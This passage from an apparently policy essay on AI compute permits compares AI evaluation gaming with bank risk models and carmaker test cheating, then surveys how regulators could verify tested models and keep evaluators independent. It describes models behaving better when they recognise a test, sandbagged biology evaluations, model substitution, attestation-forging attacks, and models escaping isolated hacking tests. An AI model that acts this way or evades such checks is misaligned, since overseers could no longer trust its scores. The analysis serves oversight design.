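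One possibility is a winner's curse. If several banks honestly assess the same company's risk and the most optimistic one offers the cheapest loan, the company will borrow from that bank. Only that bank's estimate enters the register, so the recorded estimates will be too low on average even if no bank deliberately understated the risk. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think the higher interest rates show that the banks knew about the risk. That evidence is limited because the register doesn't record interest rates, and the researchers had to work them out from repayments for a small share of the loans.

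The mismatch between risk weights and actual losses was worse under the version of the rules that gave banks more freedom. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the errors, which is that rigid rules made banks keep using approved models even when circumstances changed.

Plosser and Santos considered whether the banks with little capital in the syndicated loan data are more relaxed about risk or choose only the loans they feel best about. The link between low capital and low estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time and when they accounted for how selective it was. Incompetence explains the pattern even less well, because it should produce overestimates as well as underestimates.

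The two studies disagree about which loans have the most understated risk, and each treats its finding as evidence that banks understate risk to save capital. Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting on the safest loans, and explain that a small change in reported risk saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found a larger bias on riskier loans, and explain that a bank needs a larger change there to get the same saving. Both explanations rely on the same curve relating reported risk to required capital. The opposite findings may partly reflect different ways of measuring the bias, but neither is strong evidence of the motive, because a wish to save capital could explain both.

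The link with the banks' own shortage of capital is more convincing, because all three studies found it despite using different data and methods. Together they are strong evidence that estimates fell where lower estimates saved money, but weaker evidence that bankers planned it. In an article on the policy site VoxEU, *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, Mariathasan and Merrouche call their work only a first step towards separating accidental underestimates from strategic ones.

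The banks' experience gives mixed support to Christoph's view that imperfect pricing is better than none. The estimates still contained useful information about individual loans. In the German table, the groups that banks rated as riskier did need more capital, and the approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at identifying which borrowers would default. But comparisons between banks were less reliable, because the banks in the weakest position tended to report the lowest risk. That problem matters more for permits, because a compute multiplier would mainly compare developers.

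### The output floor

In 2017, the Basel Committee, the group of regulators that writes these agreements, set tighter limits on the models. It raised the lowest default probability a bank may use and gave more detailed instructions for estimating risk. It also introduced an output floor. Once the floor takes full effect, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard weights, whatever its own models produce.

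For example, if a bank has €100 billion of company loans with a standard weight of 100%, the standard rules require €8 billion of capital. If the bank's own models give an average weight of 50%, the requirement would be only €4 billion, but the floor raises it to €5.8 billion. Lowering the average weight from 50% to 40% would not reduce the requirement, because the floor already sets it.

But a bank whose loans really deserve a 50% weight must also hold the extra €1.8 billion. It could replace some of them with riskier loans and owe no more capital until its average weight passed 72.5%. Within that range, the floor brings back the problem with the first Basel agreement. A minimum compute multiplier would have the same trade-off.

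It is too early to judge the full floor by its results because it is taking effect slowly. Under the law the EU adopted in 2024, the floor began at 50% in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The UK chose to start in January 2027. Behn and colleagues reported in 2021 that bank lobby groups were resisting the reforms.

Regulators also tried inspecting banks' models more closely. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that better supervision alone would solve the problem, even if supervisors supplied the models themselves, because banks would adapt their behaviour to any fixed model.

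In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold capital against their assets without weighting those assets by risk. The equivalent for AI would be a flat permit rate, which would remove the reason to manipulate a multiplier but also any reward for being safer.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) is more optimistic about risk weights, which it describes as estimates that have proved useful in practice. It proposes a similar measure for AI models:

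**compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and the most widely used systems in the industry. A powerful model kept inside a laboratory would have almost no reach and so would appear almost free of risk. The proposal therefore sets a small minimum for reach once a model's capabilities pass a threshold. With illustrative numbers, multiplying compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by an autonomy of 0.8 and a minimum reach of 0.1 would give 4 × 10^25 instead of nearly zero. A developer could still lower the result by understating autonomy, which has no minimum. A model's autonomy score would also fall if a competitor released a more autonomous system, even if the model itself stayed the same.

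### How carmakers used the slack in a test

European carmakers had a similar incentive. From 2009, the EU limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each company's new cars, and several countries taxed cars according to their official emissions figures. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns, so the same laboratory test produced the official figures for both emissions and fuel use.

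Until 2017, that test was a gentle drive of about 20 minutes on rollers. The rules allowed carmakers to choose a favourable version of the car, charge its battery fully beforehand, run the test at a comfortable temperature, and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. Carmakers also chose and paid the companies that ran or witnessed the official tests. Researchers have since studied the same arrangement among environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

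The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, tracked the consequences in *From Laboratory to Road*, a series of reports comparing official fuel-use figures with fuel use recorded by drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. New cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42% more by 2015.

Over the same period, the official average for new European cars fell nearly 30%, from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre to about 120. With the ICCT's gaps added, average emissions on the road fell only about 8%, from roughly 185 grams in 2001 to 170 in 2015. The carmakers met their targets, but most of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. This is the closest real example of what could happen to a compute cap if multipliers fell every year but the models became no safer.

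Manipulation accounts for only part of the ICCT's gap. Some of the gap came from air conditioning and other equipment that the test ignored, and some from cars that engineers had designed to do well on the test cycle. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, although that wouldn't easily explain why the gap kept growing.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

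Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem in 2014 while working for the ICCT. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, but the third car, a BMW, generally met it. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year before it admitted the truth to American regulators, who made the case public in September 2015. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US in 2017.

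Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test, much as an AI model with evaluation awareness might. But a model can become aware of tests without anyone ordering it, whereas engineers had to write Volkswagen's software, and investigators could later find the code and ask who had ordered it.

The case also shows that it is much easier to punish firms for using illegal software than for lawfully exploiting a weak test. Volkswagen paid tens of billions of dollars in fines, compensation and repairs, while the broader gap between tested and real-world fuel use led mainly to a new test.

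### Who gains when firms game a rule

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) estimate that car buyers gained overall when carmakers gamed fuel consumption tests, because lower prices outweighed the losses from misleading fuel figures. A carmaker that games the test avoids the cost of making its cars more efficient, and competition forces it to pass some of the saving on to buyers. Buyers lose because some of them choose a car that uses more fuel than they expect. Reynaert and Sallee used Dutch fuel records to measure the gap between official and actual fuel use, and estimated both effects in a model of the car market.

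The estimated gain to buyers leaves out the extra pollution, which harms everybody. It also depends on a model of how carmakers set prices, which the researchers could not test directly.

An AI developer's customers would have even less reason to complain. A company that buys a programming assistant loses no money when the developer understates the model's ability to help with a biological weapon. It may even get a better or cheaper product, since the developer spent less on permits. The people who bear the added risk are mostly outsiders who know nothing about the test. A regulator therefore shouldn't expect customers to expose a multiplier that is too low.

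### What road testing changed

From September 2017, new car models in the EU had to pass a test for nitrogen oxides on real roads as well as in the laboratory. A driver takes the car through towns and on country roads and motorways while portable equipment measures the exhaust. At first, the car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and the EU later tightened this allowance. Emissions from new diesel cars fell substantially. Software that lowers pollution only in a laboratory doesn't help a car pass on the road, though a carmaker could still tune the car for the permitted routes and temperatures.

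For fuel and carbon dioxide, the EU introduced a longer and more realistic laboratory test instead. The ICCT found that the gap for cars in Germany shrank to about 8% in 2018 but grew to about 14% by 2022. The new test seems to have left carmakers much less room to exploit it, but they may already have begun to find new ways to do so.

New cars in the EU also carry meters that record their fuel use. According to the European Commission, data from these meters showed that plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide on the road as their official figures implied, because drivers charged them much less often than the test assumed. An error that large could occur without any cheating. An AI test could similarly underestimate risk if it assumed that users would attempt a dangerous task only once.

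### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases resemble a compute permit scheme most in the incentive they create. They differ in how easily a regulator can discover an error:

| | Bank loans | Cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the true value appear later? | Yes, when borrowers repay or default | Yes, in fuel use and exhaust gases | Only in part, through later tests or actual harm |
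| How many firms are there? | 45 German banks with their own models | Dozens of carmakers | A handful at the frontier |
| How fast does the product change? | Many loans last for years | Models stay on sale for years | New versions appear every few months |
| Can outsiders repeat the test in use? | Partly, by comparing banks with the same borrower | Yes, by buying or renting a car | Safeguards yes, hidden capabilities mostly no |

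The first difference is the most serious. A bank that estimates that each of 1,000 borrowers has a 0.06% chance of defaulting each year should expect about one default every two years. If the true chance is 0.53%, as it was for the safest-looking German loans, about five will default in the first year, so the error soon becomes obvious.

If a regulator thinks each developer has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, but the true figure is 1%, the error could easily go unnoticed. With five developers, there is a 60% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. A catastrophe would reveal the error too late to be useful, and it wouldn't necessarily show that the tests were at fault, because harm doesn't depend only on the model.

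This problem is worse for AI because developers replace models so quickly. Behn and colleagues first circulated their study in 2014, seven years after the German reform, and Volkswagen sold cars with the illegal software in America for about six years before regulators exposed it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex only three months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By the time anyone had comparable evidence about a model, its developer would have already used the cheap permits and replaced the model many times.

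Outsiders can test a model's safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from the public version, much as the West Virginia researchers road-tested an ordinary car. This doesn't work for capabilities, because the refusals and filters hide what the model could do without them. Watching how people use the model wouldn't help much either, since very few try to make a biological weapon.

In some respects, though, an AI regulator would be better placed than a bank supervisor. A bank can't make the same loan again under different conditions, but a regulator that keeps a copy of a model can run it thousands of times and retest it years later with better methods. If a later test produced a higher score, the regulator would know that the original multiplier was too low without waiting for an attack. The regulator could also use Plosser and Santos's design by giving one model to several evaluators and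 checking whether some consistently report less risk.

Statistical analysis of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records exposed the German banks, but there are too few AI developers for that approach. A regulator could, however, examine each developer far more thoroughly than bank supervisors could examine hundreds of models. Its staff would risk growing too close to the few companies they oversee. Behn and colleagues find in their 2025 review that banks have less room for discretion when there is more distance between them and their supervisors.

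## How can a regulator know that the tested model is the one being trained and used?

The West Virginia researchers could road-test the same diesel cars that Volkswagen sold to everybody else. An AI regulator can't easily do the equivalent, because a model is a very large file of numbers on computers that the developer controls. The developer can swap or change that file within hours, with no outward sign. Even a well-designed test therefore gives the right multiplier only if four claims are true:

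1. The declared training run produced this model, with the declared amount of compute.
2. The testers ran the test on this model.
3. The test gave the score that the regulator received.
4. The developer is now using or selling this model.

A dishonest developer could leave part of the training out of its records, submit a weaker version for testing, or delete the test runs in which the model did well. It could also keep training the model after the test. The claim that the tested model is the one in use can become false without any dishonesty, since developers routinely update their products and give them better tools.

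Checking such claims from outside is now a research field. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a developer's weights or data centres, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Most of the methods are immature. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the tools for verifying a treaty on AI training "aren't ready to deploy today". He says he is not an expert, but the evidence on the individual methods mostly supports him.

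### Fingerprints and later changes

The simplest check is already mature and uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash. The regulator would record the model's hash when it tests the model, and an inspector would later compute the hash of the model in use and compare the two. The calculation takes minutes, even for a file of several hundred gigabytes.

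However, the inspector has to compute the fingerprint from the file that is running, because a developer asked to send the fingerprint could send the old one. The regulator also needs to identify more than the weights. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights in different harnesses, so a fingerprint of the weights would have been identical both times. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that the fingerprint also cover the model's prompts, tools, memory and resource limits.

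A fingerprint mismatch doesn't show how much the model has changed. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run alters the fingerprint as completely as another month of training does. The regulator must decide which changes require a new test, but frequent retesting creates more chances for error.

deVadoss simulated a system that had to pass its test again 24 times. Each time, it had a 70% chance of being a good version, which failed at 2% of its tasks. Otherwise it failed at 5%, the level at which it should no longer pass. When the auditor simply repeated the same test, at least one bad version passed in 23% of the simulated histories. Halving the allowed chance of error at every retest cut that to 1%, but then only 21% of the good versions passed. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would get many chances at a lucky result, unless the regulator made the test so strict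 that most honest updates failed.

### Testing on attested hardware

Attestation is technical proof that a stated program or model ran on stated hardware without alteration. The chip holds a secret key that its manufacturer installed. At start-up, the system computes a fingerprint of the software it is about to run and signs the fingerprint with the key, and an outsider can check the signature. For a permit test, a signed report could contain the score, along with fingerprints of the weights, the harness and the questions.

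If the chip keeps its memory encrypted while it works, attestation would also allow testing without the developer handing over its weights or the evaluator revealing its questions. Encryption slows the work somewhat, but the chip still does the ordinary calculation only once, so attestation should take far less computation than a mathematical proof of every step.

Its weakness is that the developer, or a cloud company that depends on the developer's business, would often control the machine. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a way for a dishonest cloud host to forge attestation reports on AMD's server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The host skips two steps that should lock the chip's memory routing at start-up. The protection then doesn't load properly, but the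 system reports that it did. The attack worked every time and needed no physical access. AMD has since listed firmware updates, but a regulator would have to know that the host had installed them.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes a different flaw, found by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Attestation covers which software is running but not which server the checker has reached, so an attacker could silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. In a permit test, an evaluator could verify one machine and then receive answers from another. Inspectors could reduce the risk by bringing their own hardware or watching the test in person, though that would be less convenient.

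Signed reports also have to stay credible for years if the regulator plans to correct permit bills later. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that US security agencies and eight large technology companies have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A permit regulator would be wise to use it from the start, since anyone who broke an older signature scheme could forge backdated reports.

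### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. For each answer the model gives, the developer generates a proof that the committed weights produced it from the question asked. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust the chip.

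The most advanced public example for a large language model is probably FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its measured costs on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model |
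| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Extra work compared with running the model normally | 72 times per chip, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

A 72-fold overhead rules out proving every answer a company sells, but proving only the answers in a test may be feasible. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on its 71 hacking tasks. At FlashProve's speed, proving one full-length run of each task would take a single H100 about a year, or 100 of them about four days. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per H100, this would cost roughly $27,000. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, but even a hundred times as much would be less than the $3.5 million that one point of the risk score is worth on the example run.

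The regulator could also demand proofs for only a random sample of answers, as long as the developer had committed to all its answers beforehand. To lower a score by ten percentage points, a developer has to fake the answers to at least 10% of the tasks. If the regulator checks 50 tasks at random, its chance of finding at least one fake is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%.

The larger obstacle is that FlashProve doesn't yet fit the way companies run their models. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the prototype works on a version of Maverick that does its arithmetic in whole numbers, but companies normally use floating-point numbers, whose results vary slightly with rounding. When the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point runs with the whole-number model's first choice of each token, none matched all the way through. A check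 that required an exact match would therefore reject honest answers, while a looser one would leave a dishonest developer some room to cheat.

The main benchmark also used a context window of only 1,024 tokens, while a model working on a hacking task may need far more. Ticong notes that the code is an unmaintained research artefact and that Anthropic has not announced any use of it in its commercial services. FlashProve also covers only individual replies, so to prove a score, the developer would also have to show that the tools returned genuine results and that the marking was correct. The regulator could redo the marking itself if it had the transcripts.

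### Records of the test

Rerunning part of the work is less elegant but closer to being usable. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which devices on a data centre's network cables would capture evidence of what the machines were doing. The operator would be committed to those records before inspectors picked some at random and examined them on machines with no outside connection, for example by rerunning the calculation. The design keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature. Rerunning 1% of a test takes about 1% of the test's compute, but the inspectors need a secure place where they can use the developer's weights.

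Good records also help when the evaluator makes a mistake. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* discusses what happens if an evaluator discovers months later that it set up a harness wrongly. In summer 2026, several companies' models reached real systems from supposedly isolated hacking tests, and the evaluation company Irregular traced its customers' cases to the same fault in one scenario. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had done this. The commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt". For a permit test, the receipt would have to include the model version and the configuration, so that the regulator could find every multiplier that a faulty test had affected.

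### Comparing the tested model with the one on sale

A regulator that can only send questions to a model can still look for a substitution, at little cost and with existing technology. It would ask the tested model and the public one the same questions many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Suppose the tested model gives a certain answer 60% of the time and the public one 50%. With about 400 answers from each, the regulator would detect that difference four times in five.

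But the check is much weaker if the developer switches models for only some customers. If a tenth of them get a different model, the gap in that example shrinks from ten points to one, and the regulator needs nearly 40,000 answers from each version. Innocent differences also complicate the comparison, because the public version usually has filters and a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that the tested version may have lacked.

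A developer could also recognise the regulator's account and answer its questions with the tested model while giving other customers a different one. To detect this, inspectors would have to pose as ordinary customers, using several accounts and asking typical questions. Even then, they would learn nothing about a stronger model kept for internal use, which may matter most if the developer uses it for its own research.

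### Training logs and cloud records

The permit obligation also depends on how much compute produced the model, and a regulator can estimate that in two independent ways. For the main training run of a standard language model,

**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

where only the parameters that the model uses for each token count. A model that uses a trillion parameters and trains on 80 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4. The cloud company's records give the other estimate:

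**compute ≈ chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time**

Suppose the developer rented 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed. The run should have taken about 139 days. If the cloud company billed for 200 days, the developer has to explain to the regulator what the chips did for the other 61, which is enough time for another 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. There may be a good explanation, such as failed experiments.

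A developer could try to prevent this comparison by spreading a run over several cloud companies or disguising it as many small jobs. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, develop a method for detecting this from what cloud companies can realistically observe. The comparison is harder when a developer owns its data centres, because it then writes both sets of records.

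Researchers have proposed physical checks for that case. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way for the operator of a computing cluster to prove that it ran no undeclared jobs. The method does not show whether the declared jobs comply with the rules. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores measuring the electric current the chips draw and comparing it with a reference recording of the declared work. A developer that could tamper with the recording could make a different workload pass as the declared one.

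None of this ties the finished model to the declared run. To establish that link, the developer would have to fingerprint its checkpoints throughout training. Inspectors could then pick a few stretches of training at random, rerun each from its starting checkpoint and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of a run like Grok 4's would cost about $5 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the run's total cost.

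### Verified compute disclosures

In November 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a detailed plan for auditing how a whole company uses its compute. Under the plan, each company would log every job on its chips. An entry for a research job would record who ran it, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for a customer's request would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the conversation is used in training. The log would also keep the conversation itself, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to store it.

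The company would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that make its models more capable and those that don't. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. In an invented example, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the research it says does not improve capabilities.

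Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims and that there is no other compute hidden from them. A company can cheat by misleading them about either. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about work on outside computers and about capability research that the company labels as something else. They point out that staff can do both without an outright lie, by stretching the definitions. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

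Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. This figure comes from their reasoning about a proposed system, not from an audit in which somebody tried to cheat. In their blog post about the plan, they say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

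If the 6% figure also held for permits, understated compute would be a smaller problem for the regulator than a manipulated multiplier. Understating the example run's compute by 6% would save a developer with a multiplier of 1.5 about $45 million, while getting the multiplier down to 0.8 would save $350 million. The disclosures would do little to prevent the larger saving, because they cover what a company does with its chips, not what its models can do. Lifland treats capability measurement as a separate requirement, necessary for some ways of slowing AI development and highly desirable for all of them.

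An auditor who can see every job in the logs could still confirm that a model with the tested fingerprint is serving customers, and could notice if the developer trained it for another three weeks after the test. The logs might also show a run that trained the model to give wrong answers about pathogens.

### The sealed audit

Fingerprints and logs don't stop a model from behaving better when it recognises a test. deVadoss proposes using a secret sample of real cases as the test, so that the two don't differ. Before an audit period starts, the auditor randomly chooses which cases to judge, for example 400 of the next million requests. It publishes an encrypted commitment to the list, so nobody else can read the list yet and the auditor can't change it later. The system then handles all million requests as usual. Afterwards, the auditor judges the 400 and reveals the list, so everyone can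 confirm that it chose them in advance.

Neither the model nor the developer can tell which requests are on the list, so the model can't behave differently on them. The failure rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use. deVadoss calculated how a system that goes wrong in more than 5% of cases, and so should fail, would do in an audit of 400 cases. The system passes with 11 failures or fewer, and it fails 60% less often than usual when it recognises an audited case.

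| Share of audited cases the system recognises | Chance of wrongly passing, true failure rate 6% | Chance of wrongly passing, true failure rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| Half | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| Three-quarters | 33.0% | 6.1% |
| All | 74.3% | 37.1% |
| Sealed audit | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

These numbers follow from demanding assumptions, and deVadoss says that all the evidence is synthetic and that no language model was involved. Someone must be able to judge afterwards whether each case was a failure, and the system must not be able to detect this judging. The judge must also be independent, because a developer that controls the judging can corrupt the result whatever the sample.

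A sealed audit could help a permit regulator check safeguards, but it would struggle with rare events. deVadoss considers a system that fails in 15% of cases of one kind and 2% of all others. If the first kind makes up 1% of use, an audit of 400 cases passes the system 85% of the time. To assess that kind reliably, the auditor would need about 312 examples of it, and so 31,200 cases in total. Dangerous requests are probably much rarer. If they made up one request in 100,000, the auditor would have to judge about 31 million cases.

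The auditor could keep the number of requests manageable by sampling only those that an automatic filter had flagged as dangerous. But it would then miss every dangerous request that got past the filter, which are the failures it most needs to count. It also couldn't judge the conversations of customers whose contracts forbid storing them, and a careful attacker would have good reason to be one of those customers.

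A sealed audit also comes too late to change the original multiplier, because it can start only when people are using the finished model. Its result could still change the bill at settlement. The audit measures what the model does with its safeguards in place, so it can't show what a thief could get from a stolen copy.

### An honest record of a poor test

The score could still be far too low even if the regulator knows which run produced the model, has a proof of every answer in the test, and has confirmed that customers are using the same version. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the harness settings, and a proof of the lower score would have been just as valid as a proof of the higher one. A model that its developer had trained to fail at biology would also pass these checks, because the regulator would have fingerprinted the weights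 that produce the failures.

Requiring proof could lead to worse tests. Results from short, rigid tests are the easiest to prove, and FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens suits a biology quiz much better than a long hacking task. But some hacking ability shows only in very long runs, so a regulator that accepted only results developers could easily prove would miss much of the ability it was trying to measure.

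## Who should run the evaluations, and who should choose and pay them?

Somebody has to insist on the long hacking task even when the short quiz would be easier to prove, and a developer whose permit bill depends on the result is a poor choice for that role. Christoph doesn't say what would make his evaluations independent. The companies that tested European cars were outsiders, but they worked for the carmakers. An AI evaluator that owns no shares in a developer and takes no fee from it may still depend on it for an invitation, enough time, access to the right models and permission to publish.

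### What the developer still controls

Developers now usually pick their own evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. This choice can lower a score without any dishonesty. Suppose five honest evaluators would give the same model risk scores of 52, 55, 58, 61 and 64 because their methods differ. A developer that knows how they tend to score can hire the one that would report 52, which saves it $21 million on the example run compared with the average score of 58.

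Payment can tie an evaluator more closely to the developer it evaluates. In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models in-house. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a separate business relationship.

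On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with them, or receive pay that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business.

Refusing payment from AI companies reduces an evaluator's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. METR is funded by donations and reported about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it needs access to AI companies' unreleased models, and it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have also questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

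The developer also decides how long the evaluator gets. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days and received four, according to WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Companies already hurry evaluators because they want to release their products. A risk multiplier would give them another reason, since testers with less time find less of what a model can do.

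Finally, a developer can control what an evaluator publishes, even after giving it unusually generous access. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

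A company may have good reasons to remove evidence from a public report. METR (2025) compared the public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report and found the cuts justified on balance. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So an evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still report unwelcome findings, at least while those findings don't affect what the developer pays for permits.

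A permit regulator could partly solve the publication problem by receiving the full evidence in confidence, but the other forms of dependence would still affect the score before it reached the regulator.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that a regulator can fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. State rules required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their trial lasted two years and covered 473 plants, about half of which they picked at random to follow new rules:

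- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not bargain over it or withhold it.
- Other technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The old system had largely failed. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. A developer would have a similar reason to want a score just below a cutoff if its risk multiplier depended on which band the score fell in.

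Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The improvement held when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors under both systems. So the auditors knew how to measure pollution and had misreported it because of who hired and paid them.

The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violations.

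The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, payment from a central fund or repeat measurement. A regulator that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller effect. Pollution readings could also be checked by measuring the plant again, but a repeat test of a model may miss the same hidden abilities as the original test.

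Random assignment should still help with AI, even though few organisations can test a frontier model. In the example with five evaluators, it would remove the developer's expected gain of $21 million. Repeat tests would expose invented results and careless work, and they would be easier to run than in Gujarat because a stored copy of a model doesn't change from day to day as a factory's emissions do.

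Paying evaluators a bonus for accuracy, judged by whether their score matches a repeat test, gives them no reason to try an unusual method that the other team might not use. Two teams with the same weak harness will also agree on the same low score. A regulator could instead pay a bonus for finding an ability that others had missed, provided another team can reproduce it. Evaluators would then have a motive to look harder, but also to make models look more dangerous, so the reproduction would have to be strict.

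### A simulated market for evaluations

No comparable experiment exists for AI evaluators, but Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulation in which such questions can be explored. It contains six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator then publishes scores. A developer's published score can only rise:

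**published score = the higher of last month's published score and this month's measured score**

Because of random error, developers benefit from submitting often, as they do on Chatbot Arena. In one version of the simulation, the evaluator has a conflict of interest. It charges developers for each submission, lets them keep the best of several results and sells early access. Dave and colleagues wanted to know whether this harms customers by directing investment to the developers that submit most aggressively.

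In one study, developers and funders either followed fixed rules or were played by language models that reasoned about what to do. When evaluators sold submissions, market concentration, the extent to which a few developers dominate, increased in one version and decreased in the other. The comparison was also small, so it gives no basis for predicting whether evaluators that sell submissions would help or hurt the largest companies.

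The simulation's results are more consistent for private test questions. When language models made the decisions, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between a developer's score and its customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks. On the other three, the gap widened in every run. The change went in the same direction under both versions of the decision-makers on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

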